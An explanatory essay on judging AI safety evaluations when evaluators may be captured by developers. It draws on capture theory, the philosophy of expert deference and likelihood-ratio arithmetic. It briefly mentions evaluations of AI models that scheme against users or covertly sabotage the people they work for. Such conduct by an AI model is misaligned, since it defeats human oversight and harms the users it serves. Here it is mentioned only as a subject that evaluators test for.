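# How to Weigh Expert Evaluations of AI Systems When the Evaluating Institutions May Be Captured

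## Who evaluates AI systems, and what it means for an evaluator to be captured

AI evaluation is the testing of AI systems to find out what they can do, how they behave and what harm they could cause. Few people outside the field can run such tests or check the results, so governments, businesses and ordinary users rely mostly on evaluators to learn whether a system is safe. An evaluator is a person or body that tests a system, or reviews its developer's claims about it, and reports a judgement. Many evaluators depend on the developer for access to the system, and some depend on it for income. Others work for governments that have their own interest in the result. Anyone who relies on an evaluator's report has to ask whether the evaluator was competent and whether it was free to report what it found.

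### What evaluators do

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) separates evaluation, which measures or analyses the properties of a system or the organisation behind it, from verification, which checks whether a particular claim is true. An audit, as the paper defines it, does both and relies on deep access to information that the company does not publish.

Most evaluations so far are capability tests, in which the evaluator sets the system tasks, such as breaking into a computer network, and counts how many it completes. In a behaviour test, or "propensity evaluation", the evaluator builds a situation in which the system could, say, deceive its user, and counts how often it does. The two kinds of test can give different results, because a system may be able to do something dangerous but almost never do it.

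In a newer kind of evaluation, the developer writes a report arguing that the risk from its models is acceptable, and an outside evaluator checks the evidence and judges whether the conclusion follows. METR, a non-profit research group, reviewed a report by the developer Anthropic in this way. The report covered sabotage, the danger that a model might covertly undermine the people it works for. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review among the first audits to reach level 1 on their four-level scale of assurance. They consider level 1 the peak of current practice. They think levels 3 and 4, at which an auditor could begin to rule out deception by the company, are not yet feasible. The paper's co-authors include METR employees, so its favorable assessment of METR's review is not independent.

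### Four kinds of evaluator

The developer's own staff do much of the testing. They know the system best and have the fullest access to it, but their employer wants to release it. Brundage and colleagues describe internal pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early.

Non-profits such as METR test AI systems from outside the companies that build them. Apollo Research, known for testing whether models scheme against their users, used to be in this group. On 20 January 2026 it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a company that can make a profit but has a public purpose written into its charter (Apollo Research, 2026). It also planned a separate team to sell safety products. An evaluator can therefore change from a non-profit to a commercial organisation.

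Commercial auditors assess a system for a fee. Large professional firms are now entering this market. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic has set up an evaluation practice with the consultancy Accenture.

Government institutes are the fourth kind of evaluator. The main ones are the UK's AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a unit of the US Commerce Department. Both have tested models before release, and Brundage and colleagues credit them with finding safety problems that developers then fixed. Their staff do not depend on developers' fees, but they do answer to political superiors.

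All outside evaluators need something that only the developer can give. Most have the same access to a model as any customer, and the few with more access get it under confidential contracts. Kalkar and colleagues conclude that the leading developers largely decide what evaluators assess, who does the testing, who pays and what the public can read.

### The White House accord

Demand for commercial auditors is about to jump. On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes a two-page document with four layers of control. A company that trains the most capable models should monitor their abilities and behaviour. An internal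 team should check that the monitoring works, and an independent external auditor or evaluator should check it again. An independent committee of the board should receive everyone's reports and make sure staff fix the problems.

None of this has legal force. Eastland reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that Trump called the accord "morally binding". The accord had no dates until 3 December 2026, when the administration's AI task force met the six companies and the White House published milestones. The milestones below are taken from Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

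| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up a team of its own staff to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an auditor from outside the company |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a plan, with dates, for technical safeguards |
| 31 January 2027 | Bring minimum in-house standards for those safeguards into force |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene independent board members to check that the company is keeping to the accord |

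The auditor's job has become vaguer. In September, it was to assess whether a company's controls work. In the December statement, which CNA quoted, the companies are to hire an auditor "to monitor model safety", which could be a much broader or much narrower job.

The companies have four weeks from the announcement to choose their auditors. Stan observed that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Business Standard's *US AI accord* pointed out that the accord creates no common government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing. The signatories are to work out standards in regular meetings among themselves. By 2027 the public may be reading six verdicts, reached by different methods, from auditors whom the audited companies picked.

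### Credentials and official standing

People who cannot check an evaluation themselves tend to judge it by the evaluator's credentials or official standing. A credential is a mark of competence given by others, such as a degree, a post, a licence or a record of peer-reviewed work. Official standing is authority that comes from a government mandate or formal appointment, whatever the holder's competence. Someone can have one without the other. For example, a professor of computer science may hold no public role, and a newly appointed official may never have tested a model.

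A doctorate shows that examiners once judged its holder able to do research, and an appointment shows that someone chose the evaluator for the role. Neither shows what the evaluator has since agreed to keep confidential or how an unwelcome finding would affect the evaluator's career. Those depend on contracts and chains of command, which can change while the degree and job title stay the same.

An evaluator can have official recognition without controlling the tests it contributes to. In 2025, Kenya's AI Safety Institute took part in an international test of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kenyan researchers built new tasks on fraud and phishing, translated test data into Kiswahili and received credit as co-authors. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise, and no record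 shows Kenya running the models. Under the paper's definition, an evaluation is independent only if the evaluators can use their own judgement and communicate their findings without undue influence from the developer or the infrastructure provider. They must also be able to run and repeat the tests, and to continue their work over time.

In medicine and accountancy, licensing bodies do part of this checking for the public. AI evaluation has no established licensing body, though several US states have begun to build something like one. Kalkar and colleagues list the new laws. California will let a state agency designate "independent verification organisations" that can show expertise, independence and documented methods. Designation is due by 2028, but no developer has to use one of these organisations. A companion law requires AI auditors to register by 2029. Illinois goes further and requires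 large developers to have their catastrophic-risk assessments audited by outsiders every year, starting in 2028, a year after the accord's hiring deadline.

Anyone can currently call themselves an AI auditor, and no authority can bar a bad one from practising. Licensing auditors would not be enough, because a licence certifies competence far better than independence. Enron and Wirecard both had professional auditors, and Brundage and colleagues cite their collapses as warnings about auditors who depend on a few large clients for their income.

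The short track record is harder to fix by law. People learn to trust a weather forecaster by comparing forecasts with the weather. An AI evaluator's judgment that the risk of catastrophe is low is harder to check, because a catastrophe would probably not have followed in the next year even if the evaluator had been careless. Developers also keep changing their systems after the test, so when something goes wrong, it may be unclear whether the evaluator missed the problem or it wasn't there to find. With so few past verdicts to score, a reader has to rely more on what is known about the evaluator's position.

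### Where the idea of capture comes from

Economists and political scientists developed the idea of capture to describe regulators, the public agencies that set and enforce rules for an industry. Its best-known source is Stigler's 1971 article *The theory of economic regulation*. Stigler argued that, as a rule, regulation "is acquired by the industry", which then shapes it for its own benefit, and he rejected the belief that regulation exists mainly to protect the public. An industry may want subsidies, but it often prefers control over new competitors. Stigler noted that the US Civil Aeronautics Board had not let in a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938.

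Stigler's example was the weight limits that American states put on trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking business from the railways. He expected the limits to reflect the strength of the interests involved, and compared them across the states. Limits were looser where farmers owned many trucks, where railway hauls were long (trucks competed mainly on short ones) and where the roads were good. These three factors accounted for about half of the variation in the limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. The railways' influence was obvious in Texas and Louisiana, where a truck could carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the train.

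Stigler's article has become the standard reference for "regulatory capture", though he never used the phrase in it, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*. An essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the article's five core weaknesses and cites the words "as a rule" as the main example.

A more damaging criticism concerns the step from who gains to who is in control. Almost any rule benefits somebody, so a search for winners will nearly always find some. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, accept that capture is real but think that scholars and journalists diagnose it far too readily. They define it as a process that consistently or repeatedly directs regulation away from the public interest and towards the interests of the regulated industry, through the intent and action of the industry itself.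 Anyone alleging it should therefore:

- offer an account of the public interest that others could show to be wrong;
- show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's;
- show that the industry meant to bring this about, and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

A motive alone does not prove capture. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, wrote to a railway president advising him not to seek repeal of the law that had created the Interstate Commerce Commission, because he expected the commission to come to share the railways' views. Later writers quoted the letter as proof of capture. Carpenter and Moss reply that it proves only that one interested observer expected capture.

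They also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture, special interests reduce the good that regulation does, but the public is still better off with the regulation than without it. Under strong capture, the public would be better off abolishing the regulation or replacing it entirely. The same scale applies to evaluators. A safety report that a developer has softened in places can still contain true and useful findings, so it would be a mistake to discard it for that reason alone.

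### Capture without a bargain

Capture can be subtler than bribes and job offers. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, Kwak (2014) tried to explain why American bank regulators so often sided with the banks before the crash of 2007–2009, in many cases while believing that they served the public. He proposed that regulators adopt a position more easily when it comes from people they identify with, see as higher in status, or share a social circle with, and he called the result cultural capture. In 2010, staff setting up a new consumer protection bureau visited a large financial institution, where an executive mistook a bank regulator's employee for one of the visitors. The employee replied, "No, I'm one of you." Agencies usually station such examiners inside the large banks they supervise.

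AI evaluators work in similar conditions. Kalkar and colleagues report that in September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed outside evaluators in their companies with "employee-like" privileges. This access should make the evaluators' tests better informed. If Kwak is right about bank examiners, it should also make the evaluators think more like colleagues, even if no one intends it. That second effect is an inference from banking, and nobody has yet measured it in AI companies.

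A shared outlook can also push evaluators towards alarm. Eastland reported that Trump officials had long distrusted the groups best placed to review AI models because many reviewers have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good and whose supporters generally favour slowing AI development. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience". A version of this suspicion is reasonable, since Carpenter and Moss allow that interests other than industry can capture a regulator. But the same burden of proof applies, and showing that evaluators share a belief does not show that it changed their results.

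Kwak concedes that cultural capture will usually be impossible to prove, because people always have several reasons for what they believe. Carpenter and Moss would use the word "capture" only if someone intended the effect. That strictness makes sense for an accusation, but a person deciding how far to believe a safety report needs a broader definition, because a biased finding misleads whether or not anyone planned it. An evaluator is therefore best understood as captured when money, access, careers, shared outlook or orders bias its findings towards the interests of a party it should judge impartially.

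### Error, incompetence and secrecy

Whether an evaluator is right does not settle whether it is captured. Kwak warns against inferring capture from a bad outcome, since a good decision can turn out badly, as when a football team gambles on a good play and fails. Similarly, an accident does not refute an evaluator who put its risk at one in a hundred. Over time, honest errors should fall on both sides. Errors that keep favouring the same party are more suspicious, though they can also come from a flawed method that everyone in the field shares.

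Incompetence is different from capture. Brundage and colleagues note that the success of red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weak points, depends on the testers' skill, and that a model's training data may already contain a test's questions. An evaluator who overlooks such things will produce reassuring verdicts without any influence from the developer. The distinction is less clear when the developer hinders the evaluator, for instance by allowing too little time or access. The report will then favor the developer even if the evaluator is skilled and sincere.

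Secrecy is the easiest of the three to mistake for capture, because outsiders see only missing text in both cases. Developers have legitimate reasons to withhold some material, such as details that would help someone make a chemical weapon or steal the model. Brundage and colleagues accept that many relevant facts should stay confidential, and suggest that auditors publish a redacted report while giving the full version to boards and, in some cases, regulators. Removing dangerous details is ordinary caution if the evaluator's conclusion stays in the report, but removing an unfavourable conclusion protects the developer. Readers can seldom tell which has happened unless the evaluator is free to describe what kind of material was removed.

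## How far a non-expert should defer to experts

Deference is believing something because an expert says so, without judging the reasons oneself. Someone who reads that an AI system passed its safety evaluation can defer to the evaluator, try to check the reasoning, or decline to form an opinion. Philosophers disagree about which of these is reasonable, and they have mostly had honest experts in mind. Several make an exception for experts who are biased or under pressure, which is as important to readers of AI evaluations as the philosophers' general views on deference.

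### Why everyone relies on experts

*Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) begins with a list of things Hardwig believed without having the evidence himself, such as that smoking causes lung cancer. He had good reason to think that somebody else had good reasons to believe them. A lay person usually hasn't done the research, and may lack the talent to do it or even to understand the results. Hardwig still counted such beliefs as rational, because otherwise people would become less rational as their society's knowledge grew.

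Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig's example was a particle physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists collected the data, and the team then searched more than two million photographs to find 47 events of the kind they wanted. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the paper.

Hardwig argued that where expert opinion exists, a rational lay person ought not to make up their own mind. They can raise objections, but only the experts can tell whether an objection is any good. A patient who asks other doctors about a cardiologist is still dependent on experts, because the patient now relies on the other doctors.

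Hardwig also held that a lay person who trusts an expert has no evidence for the claim itself, since only the expert has that evidence. In *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, Almassi agrees that lay people depend on experts but argues that they do have evidence. This is useful when an evaluator may be captured, because if an expert's word is evidence, it can be strong or weak. Learning that the developer paid for it can weaken it without making it worthless.

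Hardwig allows that a lay person may rationally refuse to defer to experts who have a stake in the outcome, are lying, are protecting their peers or are giving in to pressure from their field. He thought these suspicions mattered less among experts, because colleagues can test a biased argument and will expose it. That is doubtful in AI evaluation, because a rival expert with only a customer's access to the model often cannot repeat a test, and is then in much the same position as the lay person.

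### Goldman's five sources of evidence

Hardwig described trust in experts as at least partly blind. Goldman (2001) thought this too pessimistic. *Experts* asks how a novice could choose between two experts who disagree, and identifies five possible sources of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals by other experts, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. Capture damages some of these sources much more than others.

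A novice can start with the experts' arguments. Goldman separates esoteric statements, which only experts can check, from exoteric ones, which a novice can check too. Expert arguments consist largely of esoteric statements, so a novice can seldom follow one all the way to its conclusion, but can still watch the debate. If one expert rebuts every point and the other leaves rebuttals unanswered, that is some evidence that the first knows more, though Goldman warns that a well-coached speaker can give the same impression.

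A sound argument is still sound if the evaluator is captured, so published reasoning keeps much of its value whoever paid for it. Capture does more damage to the debate between evaluators and their critics. If a contract denies critics the test data, they cannot find the flaws, and the evaluator appears to have won. A captured evaluator can also mislead readers without saying anything false, by leaving out a test that went badly.

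Capture does the most damage to agreement among experts as a source of evidence. Goldman shows that a second expert's agreement adds nothing if that expert would be just as likely to agree with the first whether the claim was true or false. This may be nearly the case for evaluators who all depend on the same developer.

Credentials are a form of appraisal by other experts. According to Goldman, certifiers award a credential when a candidate has mastered the methods they consider fundamental and accepts what they regard as the basic facts. A doctorate remains good evidence of competence even if its holder is later captured. A captured certifier is more dangerous because it can change what the credential shows. If a licensing board could quietly pass over auditors known for alarming findings, a licence would start to reflect how acceptable its holder was to the industry. The bodies that California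 and Illinois are creating or relying on for AI audits will need protection against this.

Evidence about experts' interests and biases is the one source that becomes more useful when capture is likely. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of studies sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Dishonesty may not explain the whole gap, since companies may have chosen to fund studies of their more promising drugs. Either way, a reader who knew only that a company-funded study was favourable had learned little, because so few of these studies were unfavourable.

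Funding is also among the easier things for a novice to check, if someone discloses it. Knowing the funding helps less when a whole field has the same bias, because the novice has no unbiased rival to compare it with. Goldman gives the example of a research community that exaggerates its findings to outsiders to attract money. In AI, the bias can go in either direction. Auditors who depend on developers' fees have a motive to understate risks, while groups whose grants depend on public concern about AI have a motive to exaggerate them.

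Goldman thought track records might be the novice's best evidence. Almost nobody today can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. Someone whose predictions keep coming true must know something, even if the novice has no idea how they make them. That person can then vouch for others, which gives the novice a reason to trust people whose own records are unknown.

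An evaluator's complete track record is hard to corrupt when its claims are checked against outcomes the developer can't influence. Track records don't help much with verdicts about catastrophic risk, which are too hard to score, but smaller claims are easier to check. If an evaluator reports that a model reliably refuses to write malicious software, users may discover within weeks that it doesn't. Readers can use such claims to judge how reliable the evaluator is, as long as it publishes its failures as well as its successes. An evaluator that needs the developer's permission to publish may have an impressive record only because embarrassing reports were never released.

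### What a lay person can look up

Goldman left open how much of this an ordinary person could manage. Anderson (2011) was more optimistic, arguing in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* that anyone with a high-school education and web access can judge whom to believe on a scientific question. She listed signs to look for. The last column of the table applies them to AI evaluators, whom she did not discuss.

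| What to judge | Signs that Anderson suggests | Difficulty with a captured AI evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Training in the field, current peer-reviewed research, recognition by other specialists | A captured evaluator may have all of these |
| Honesty | Money from an interested party, past misconduct, misleading use of data | Contracts may be secret, and omissions are hard to see |
| Responsiveness to other experts | Sharing data and methods, submitting to peer review, answering refutations | A confidentiality agreement can make an honest evaluator look evasive |
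| Consensus | Reviews of the literature, surveys of specialists, reports by scientific academies | Too few evaluators may have had the access needed to form one |

A reader needs no technical knowledge to check whether an expert answers refutations. Anderson imagines an evolution denier who says there are no transitional fossils. A palaeontologist lists a series of fossils leading from a four-legged animal to the modern whale, and the denier repeats the claim. An onlooker who knows nothing about whales can see that the denier hasn't answered the palaeontologist. Similarly, suppose critics point out that an evaluator gave a model too little time to complete its tasks, and the evaluator repeats its old conclusion in the next report without mentioning time. A reader should trust the conclusion less, even without knowing how much time the model needed.

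Anderson's test case was climate change. She followed links from Wikipedia and quickly found a survey in which 97% of the climatologists actively publishing on the subject agreed that human activity contributes significantly to warming. The philosopher Michael Fuerstein objected that few questions are so clear-cut, and gave supply-side economics as an example of one that isn't. Anderson agreed that a similar search on that subject produced only confusion, which she blamed on a lack of accessible sources.

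AI safety is closer to the economics example, because evaluators use different methods and have few settled results. Where there is no consensus, Anderson advises lay people to suspend judgement. That is sensible for someone who doesn't have to act, but not enough for a hospital manager who has to decide this month whether to use an AI system. The manager can suspend judgement about the risk but must still make the decision, and the consequences of each possible mistake then matter more.

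### The case for near-total deference

Linda Zagzebski went further than Hardwig in her 2012 book *Epistemic Authority*, holding that an authority's belief should replace a person's own reasons instead of being added to them. She compared this to stopping at a red light. A driver may be in a hurry or afraid of a fine, but one who accepts the law's authority stops because the law requires it and doesn't weigh the other considerations. Zagzebski called such a reason "preemptive". Lackey explains this view and then attacks it in *Experts and Peer Disagreement* (2018).

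Her main argument came from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. Suppose an authority answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly and a lay person 70%, and that their errors are unrelated. Out of 100 questions, they will disagree on about 34. The authority will be right on 27 of those and the lay person on 7. A lay person who sometimes overrules the authority, without a reliable way to tell when it is wrong, will be right less often than one who always defers.

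Zagzebski added evidence from experiments in which subjects predicted whether a red or a green light would flash next. When green came up 75% of the time, rats learned to choose green every time and were right 75% of the time. Humans chose green on only 75% of turns, which would have made them right about 62.5% of the time if their choices were unrelated to the actual sequence.

These figures assume that the authority is equally reliable on every question, but a captured authority would not be. Suppose it is right only 60% of the time when its funder has a stake in the answer. On 100 such questions, it and the lay person would disagree on about 46, and the lay person would be right on 28 of them. If such questions were rare, the problem would not show in the authority's excellent overall record.

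Few lay people could answer 70% of questions about AI safety correctly. Someone who can only guess would do better to follow an authority that is right 60% of the time. Capture is a reason to rely on an evaluator less, but the evaluator may still be the best source available.

Zagzebski's view has another weakness here. McMyler, in *Epistemic Authority, Preemption, and Normative Power*, points out that her first defence of it concerns what an authority believes, which can differ from what the authority says. The difference is small in an honest institution, but staff at a captured one may privately believe that a model is dangerous while the institution publicly reports that the risk is acceptable. A reader who accepts the report's conclusion is then not deferring to the experts.

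### The case against judging for oneself

Huemer (2005), in *Is Critical Thinking Epistemically Responsible?*, reached a similar conclusion by comparing three strategies: Credulity (adopting the view of most experts), Skepticism (suspending judgement), and Critical Thinking (assessing the arguments and evidence oneself). Teachers usually recommend Critical Thinking, but Huemer replied that nobody choosing between two measuring instruments, one 80% accurate and the other 60%, would pick the less accurate one because it was their own.

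Huemer argued that if the experts agree, a lay person who examines the evidence gains nothing by reaching the same conclusion, and is probably wrong if they reach a different one. If the experts disagree, he thought, the question is evidently too hard for people with more knowledge and time, so it is better to suspend judgement. He also thought that combining the experts' opinions with one's own would usually do harm, because people give too much weight to their own impressions.

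He offered no measurements of how well lay people do when they think for themselves. His argument assumes that experts will do better because they are intelligent, informed and hard-working. Mizrahi disputes this in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, citing evidence that experts' judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than novices', and that experts have much the same cognitive biases. This is a serious reason to doubt an evaluator's estimate of the chance of catastrophe, but a much weaker reason to doubt a count of the hacking tasks a model completed, since the evaluator watched the test and the reader did not.

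Huemer made an exception for biased experts, and accepted that intelligence can make bias worse by helping people rationalise what they want to believe. But he thought the exception applies only when a lay person has some reason, beyond the mere possibility of bias, to think that the experts are worse placed than ordinary people to weigh the evidence fairly, or that they haven't really tried.

A financial tie between evaluator and developer partly meets that condition, because most readers have no such tie. But a reader who sees only a redacted report has little evidence to think critically about. In Huemer's terms, discovering capture will usually move the reader from Credulity to Skepticism. It rarely justifies the opposite conclusion, because neither a bought assurance that a model is safe nor a biased warning that it is dangerous shows that the reverse is true.

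### Lackey's objection

Preemption is hard to defend when an authority says something outrageous. Zagzebski considered a doctor who tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour for life. She argued that the patient would trust their own belief that this was wrong more than they trusted the doctor, and would stop treating the doctor as an authority. Lackey objects that the patient can recognize the advice as outrageous only by using what else they know about pills, which preemption is supposed to keep out of the decision. If the patient may use that knowledge, they are weighing evidence, which Zagzebski said they should not do.

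The objection is even stronger when the evaluator is captured, because captured evaluators seldom give outrageous verdicts. They might write "The risk is low," which is also what an honest evaluator would write about a safe system. Zagzebski's safeguard works only if the authority says something absurd, which a competent evaluator under pressure from a developer will not do.

Lackey later added a worse case in *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert*. Forrai, in *Episztemikus tekintély*, reports that she had in mind doctors who touched female patients improperly. If patients must set aside their own reasons whenever a doctor speaks, an abusive doctor can exploit their deference. Hexsel defends a narrower version of preemption, which lets people disagree with an authority in a limited range of cases, and argues that it does not leave them vulnerable to predatory experts.

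A version like this could survive Lackey's objection. A reader might set aside their own opinions about whether a model is dangerous while still watching for signs that the evaluator is unreliable. The terms of the evaluator's contract are evidence about the evaluator, and the reader can consider them while deferring on the technical question. Lackey would call this weighing evidence rather than deferring. She may be right, in which case the two views recommend much the same thing in practice.

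Lackey proposes treating experts as advisers. Jurors, for example, hear expert witnesses from both sides and weigh their testimony with the rest of the evidence, and nobody tells them to treat one witness's word as final. On this model, a good expert explains their reasons, answers questions and takes objections seriously. Lackey thinks lay people can recognise these qualities even when they can't tell who is right.

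Treating an evaluator as an adviser keeps the reader alert, but the qualities Lackey lists are poor evidence of whether the evaluator has been captured. A bank examiner who has come to think like a banker, or an AI evaluator who sincerely shares the developer's outlook, may be patient and open-minded and write very clearly. Good explanations help a reader find mistakes in what the evaluator discloses, but they help much less with finding what it leaves out.

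Lackey also warns that people who lose faith in an authority they have relied on completely have nothing to fall back on, because they have ignored other evidence for years. This may help explain why exposing one bad evaluation could push a trusting public to reject good ones as well.

### Yudkowsky's test of incentives

If lay people have to watch the institution, they need some idea of what to look for. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of AI. MIRI's *Announcing “Inadequate Equilibria”* presents his 2017 book as comparing two approaches. Under "modest epistemology", people are reluctant to believe that they know better than others. Under "inadequacy analysis", they ask whether a particular system's setup would produce the right answer.

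Yudkowsky groups the causes of institutional failure under three headings, and AI auditing could suffer from all of them:

- The people who decide may not be the people who benefit. An auditor who reports bad news may lose a client, while the public, which bears the risk, pays the auditor nothing.
- One side may know things that the other cannot find out. The developer knows which internal tests went badly, and the auditor may not even know that they took place.
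- Everyone may be stuck in an arrangement that nobody can improve alone. If one auditor insists on the right to publish, developers can hire a more accommodating rival, even though all the auditors might prefer a market in which everyone insisted.

The same method can also support trust, and it can justify trusting an evaluator more on some claims than on others. An evaluator who exaggerates a model's coding ability risks embarrassment, because thousands of customers will soon discover whether the model writes good software. Evaluators have much less incentive to be accurate about whether the model would sabotage its users under rare conditions, since hardly any customer will ever find out, so a reader should be slower to defer to them on that question.

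Incentives are easy to find but also easy to misread. In *Living in an Inadequate World*, a chapter of *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), Yudkowsky himself warns that a sloppy reasoner can always conclude that physicists belong to a broken academic system and so know nothing about the Higgs boson. Such a person will see failure everywhere, whether or not it exists. A review of the book on the blog Bayesian Investor adds that if institutions' faults were obvious to the average voter, somebody would probably have fixed them. People who claim to see such faults therefore need decent evidence that they are better than average at spotting them.

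An experiment by Dan Kahan and colleagues, which Anderson describes, supports this caution. The researchers showed people the photographs and strong academic credentials of supposed climate authors. They varied whether an author described global warming as a high or a low risk, and asked whether the author was a trustworthy and knowledgeable expert. When the author called the risk high, 89% of people with egalitarian and communitarian values agreed, but only 23% of those with hierarchical and individualist values did. When the same author called the risk low, the figures were 51% and 86%. The participants were judging expertise, which a CV at least partly documents. Judgements about hidden motives have less evidence to constrain them, and are probably no fairer.

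Yudkowsky's final chapter, *Against Shooting Yourself in the Foot*, concludes that modesty and immodesty are both bad rules of thumb, because people who adopt either are liable to overcorrect. He recommends attending to the details of the case. For a reader of AI evaluations, it is useful to judge the evaluator's position, including its funding, before looking at the verdict. A reader who objects to the funding only after an unwelcome result should ask whether they would have made the same objection after a welcome one.

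All of these philosophers still leave the lay person to judge the institution. For Hardwig, the lay person has to decide whether an expert has a stake in the answer, and for Huemer, whether the experts are too biased to follow. Even Zagzebski requires them to judge conscientiously, before deferring, that the authority will do better than they would alone. Much of the information relevant to these judgments is exoteric in Goldman's sense, meaning that non-experts can assess it. Few people can tell whether a test for deception was well designed, but almost anyone can understand a contract that lets the developer block publication, if the evaluator is allowed to disclose it.

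## How much a verdict is worth when the evaluator may be captured

If a developer can block an evaluator's reports, readers have a reason to trust those reports less. Likelihood ratios can help show how much less. A report's likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the report is if a claim is true than if it is false. Readers multiply their prior odds on the claim by this ratio to get their new odds. A ratio of 9 turns even odds that a system is safe into odds of 9 to 1, or a 90% probability. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, so the report is worthless as evidence.

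### One reassuring verdict

In a simple model, an evaluator can report only "low risk" or "high risk". An independent evaluator reports "low risk" for 90% of safe systems and 10% of dangerous ones. A captured evaluator always reports "low risk". The reader can't tell whether the evaluator is captured, and gives capture a probability of c.

A safe system can get a "low risk" verdict because the evaluator is captured (probability c) or because it is independent and correct (probability 0.9(1 − c)). A dangerous system can get the same verdict because the evaluator is captured or because it is independent and mistaken (probability 0.1(1 − c)). The likelihood ratio of a reassuring verdict is therefore:

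(c + 0.9(1 − c)) / (c + 0.1(1 − c))

The last column of the table is for a reader who began at even odds.

| Probability of capture (c) | Likelihood ratio of "low risk" | Probability that the system is safe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 90% |
| 0.01 | 8.3 | 89% |
| 0.05 | 6.2 | 86% |
| 0.1 | 4.8 | 83% |
| 0.3 | 2.5 | 72% |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 63% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% |

Even a small chance of capture makes a reassuring verdict much weaker evidence. An independent evaluator wrongly reassures people about only one dangerous system in ten, but a 10% chance of capture nearly doubles that rate, which cuts the verdict's likelihood ratio almost in half.

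Greater skill can't make up for the risk of capture. However accurate the evaluator is, the ratio can't exceed 1/c, because a captured evaluator is certain to call a dangerous system safe. With no chance of capture, reassurance from an evaluator that is right 99% of the time has a ratio of 99, compared with 9 for one that is right 90% of the time. When c is 0.3, those ratios fall to 3.2 and 2.5. A credential that proves exceptional competence therefore adds little when there is a serious chance of capture, though it is very valuable when the evaluator is known to be independent.

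A reassuring verdict should also make the reader somewhat more suspicious of the evaluator. Captured evaluators always give this verdict, while independent ones give it half the time if half of all systems are safe. A reader who started with c at 0.3 should raise it to 0.46 after hearing "low risk".

Real capture is often less complete than this. Suppose a captured evaluator would still report "high risk" for the most obvious fifth of dangerous systems. With c at 0.3, the ratio for a reassuring verdict is then 3.0 instead of 2.5, so the table is somewhat pessimistic for what Carpenter and Moss would call weak capture.

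A developer might also leave an evaluator alone until it finds something bad, but this hardly changes the answer. If the evaluator is sure to be independent when the system is safe, but has a 30% chance of being captured when the system is dangerous, the ratio is 2.4. A reader estimating c should therefore ask how likely it is that this evaluator would have reported bad news if there had been any.

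### Findings against interest

In this model, only an independent evaluator reports "high risk", and it does so for 90% of dangerous systems and 10% of safe ones. If c is the chance that the evaluator is captured, the probability of a "high risk" verdict is 0.9(1 − c) for a dangerous system and 0.1(1 − c) for a safe one. A higher c makes the verdict rarer, but for any c below 1 it remains nine times as likely for a dangerous system as for a safe one. A reader who thinks an evaluator is 90% likely to be captured should therefore take its "high risk" verdict as seriously as one from an evaluator they trust completely.

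A finding that goes against the evaluator's interest is strong evidence. If an auditor whose income depends on a developer reports that the developer's model is dangerous, that income can't explain the verdict. The auditor could still be wrong, and an incompetent auditor's warning is weak evidence no matter who pays for it.

The effect reverses if the evaluator's backers want alarm. Suppose a group's grants depend on public concern about AI, and it always reports "high risk" if captured. When c is 0.3, its alarms have a likelihood ratio of only 2.5, while its reassurances keep the full 9. Readers should therefore pay attention if such a group says that a model is less dangerous than people feared.

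A reader may suspect pressure without knowing its direction. A government institute's superiors may want to attract AI companies, or they may want to justify controls on them. If c is 0.3 and the two directions are equally likely, both verdicts have a ratio of about 3.5. That is higher than the 2.5 for a verdict that known pressure favors, but the reader can no longer take the opposite verdict at full strength.

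A finding counts as against interest only if the people with power over the evaluator would have preferred a different one. Readers can easily misjudge what those people would prefer. For example, a developer that hopes to sell its model to security firms may be delighted by a report that the model is frighteningly good at finding flaws in software, even though the report sounds like bad news for the developer.

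### Several evaluators who agree

Readers who doubt one evaluator may consult others. Suppose five evaluators test the same system and all report "low risk". If all five are certainly independent and their mistakes are unrelated, the combined ratio is 9⁵, or 59,049.

If each of five evaluators independently has a 30% chance of being captured, the ratio for each is 2.5 and the combined ratio is about 100. That is far below 59,049, but it still turns even odds into 99%, so five rather doubtful evaluators can together be very convincing if the doubts about them are unrelated.

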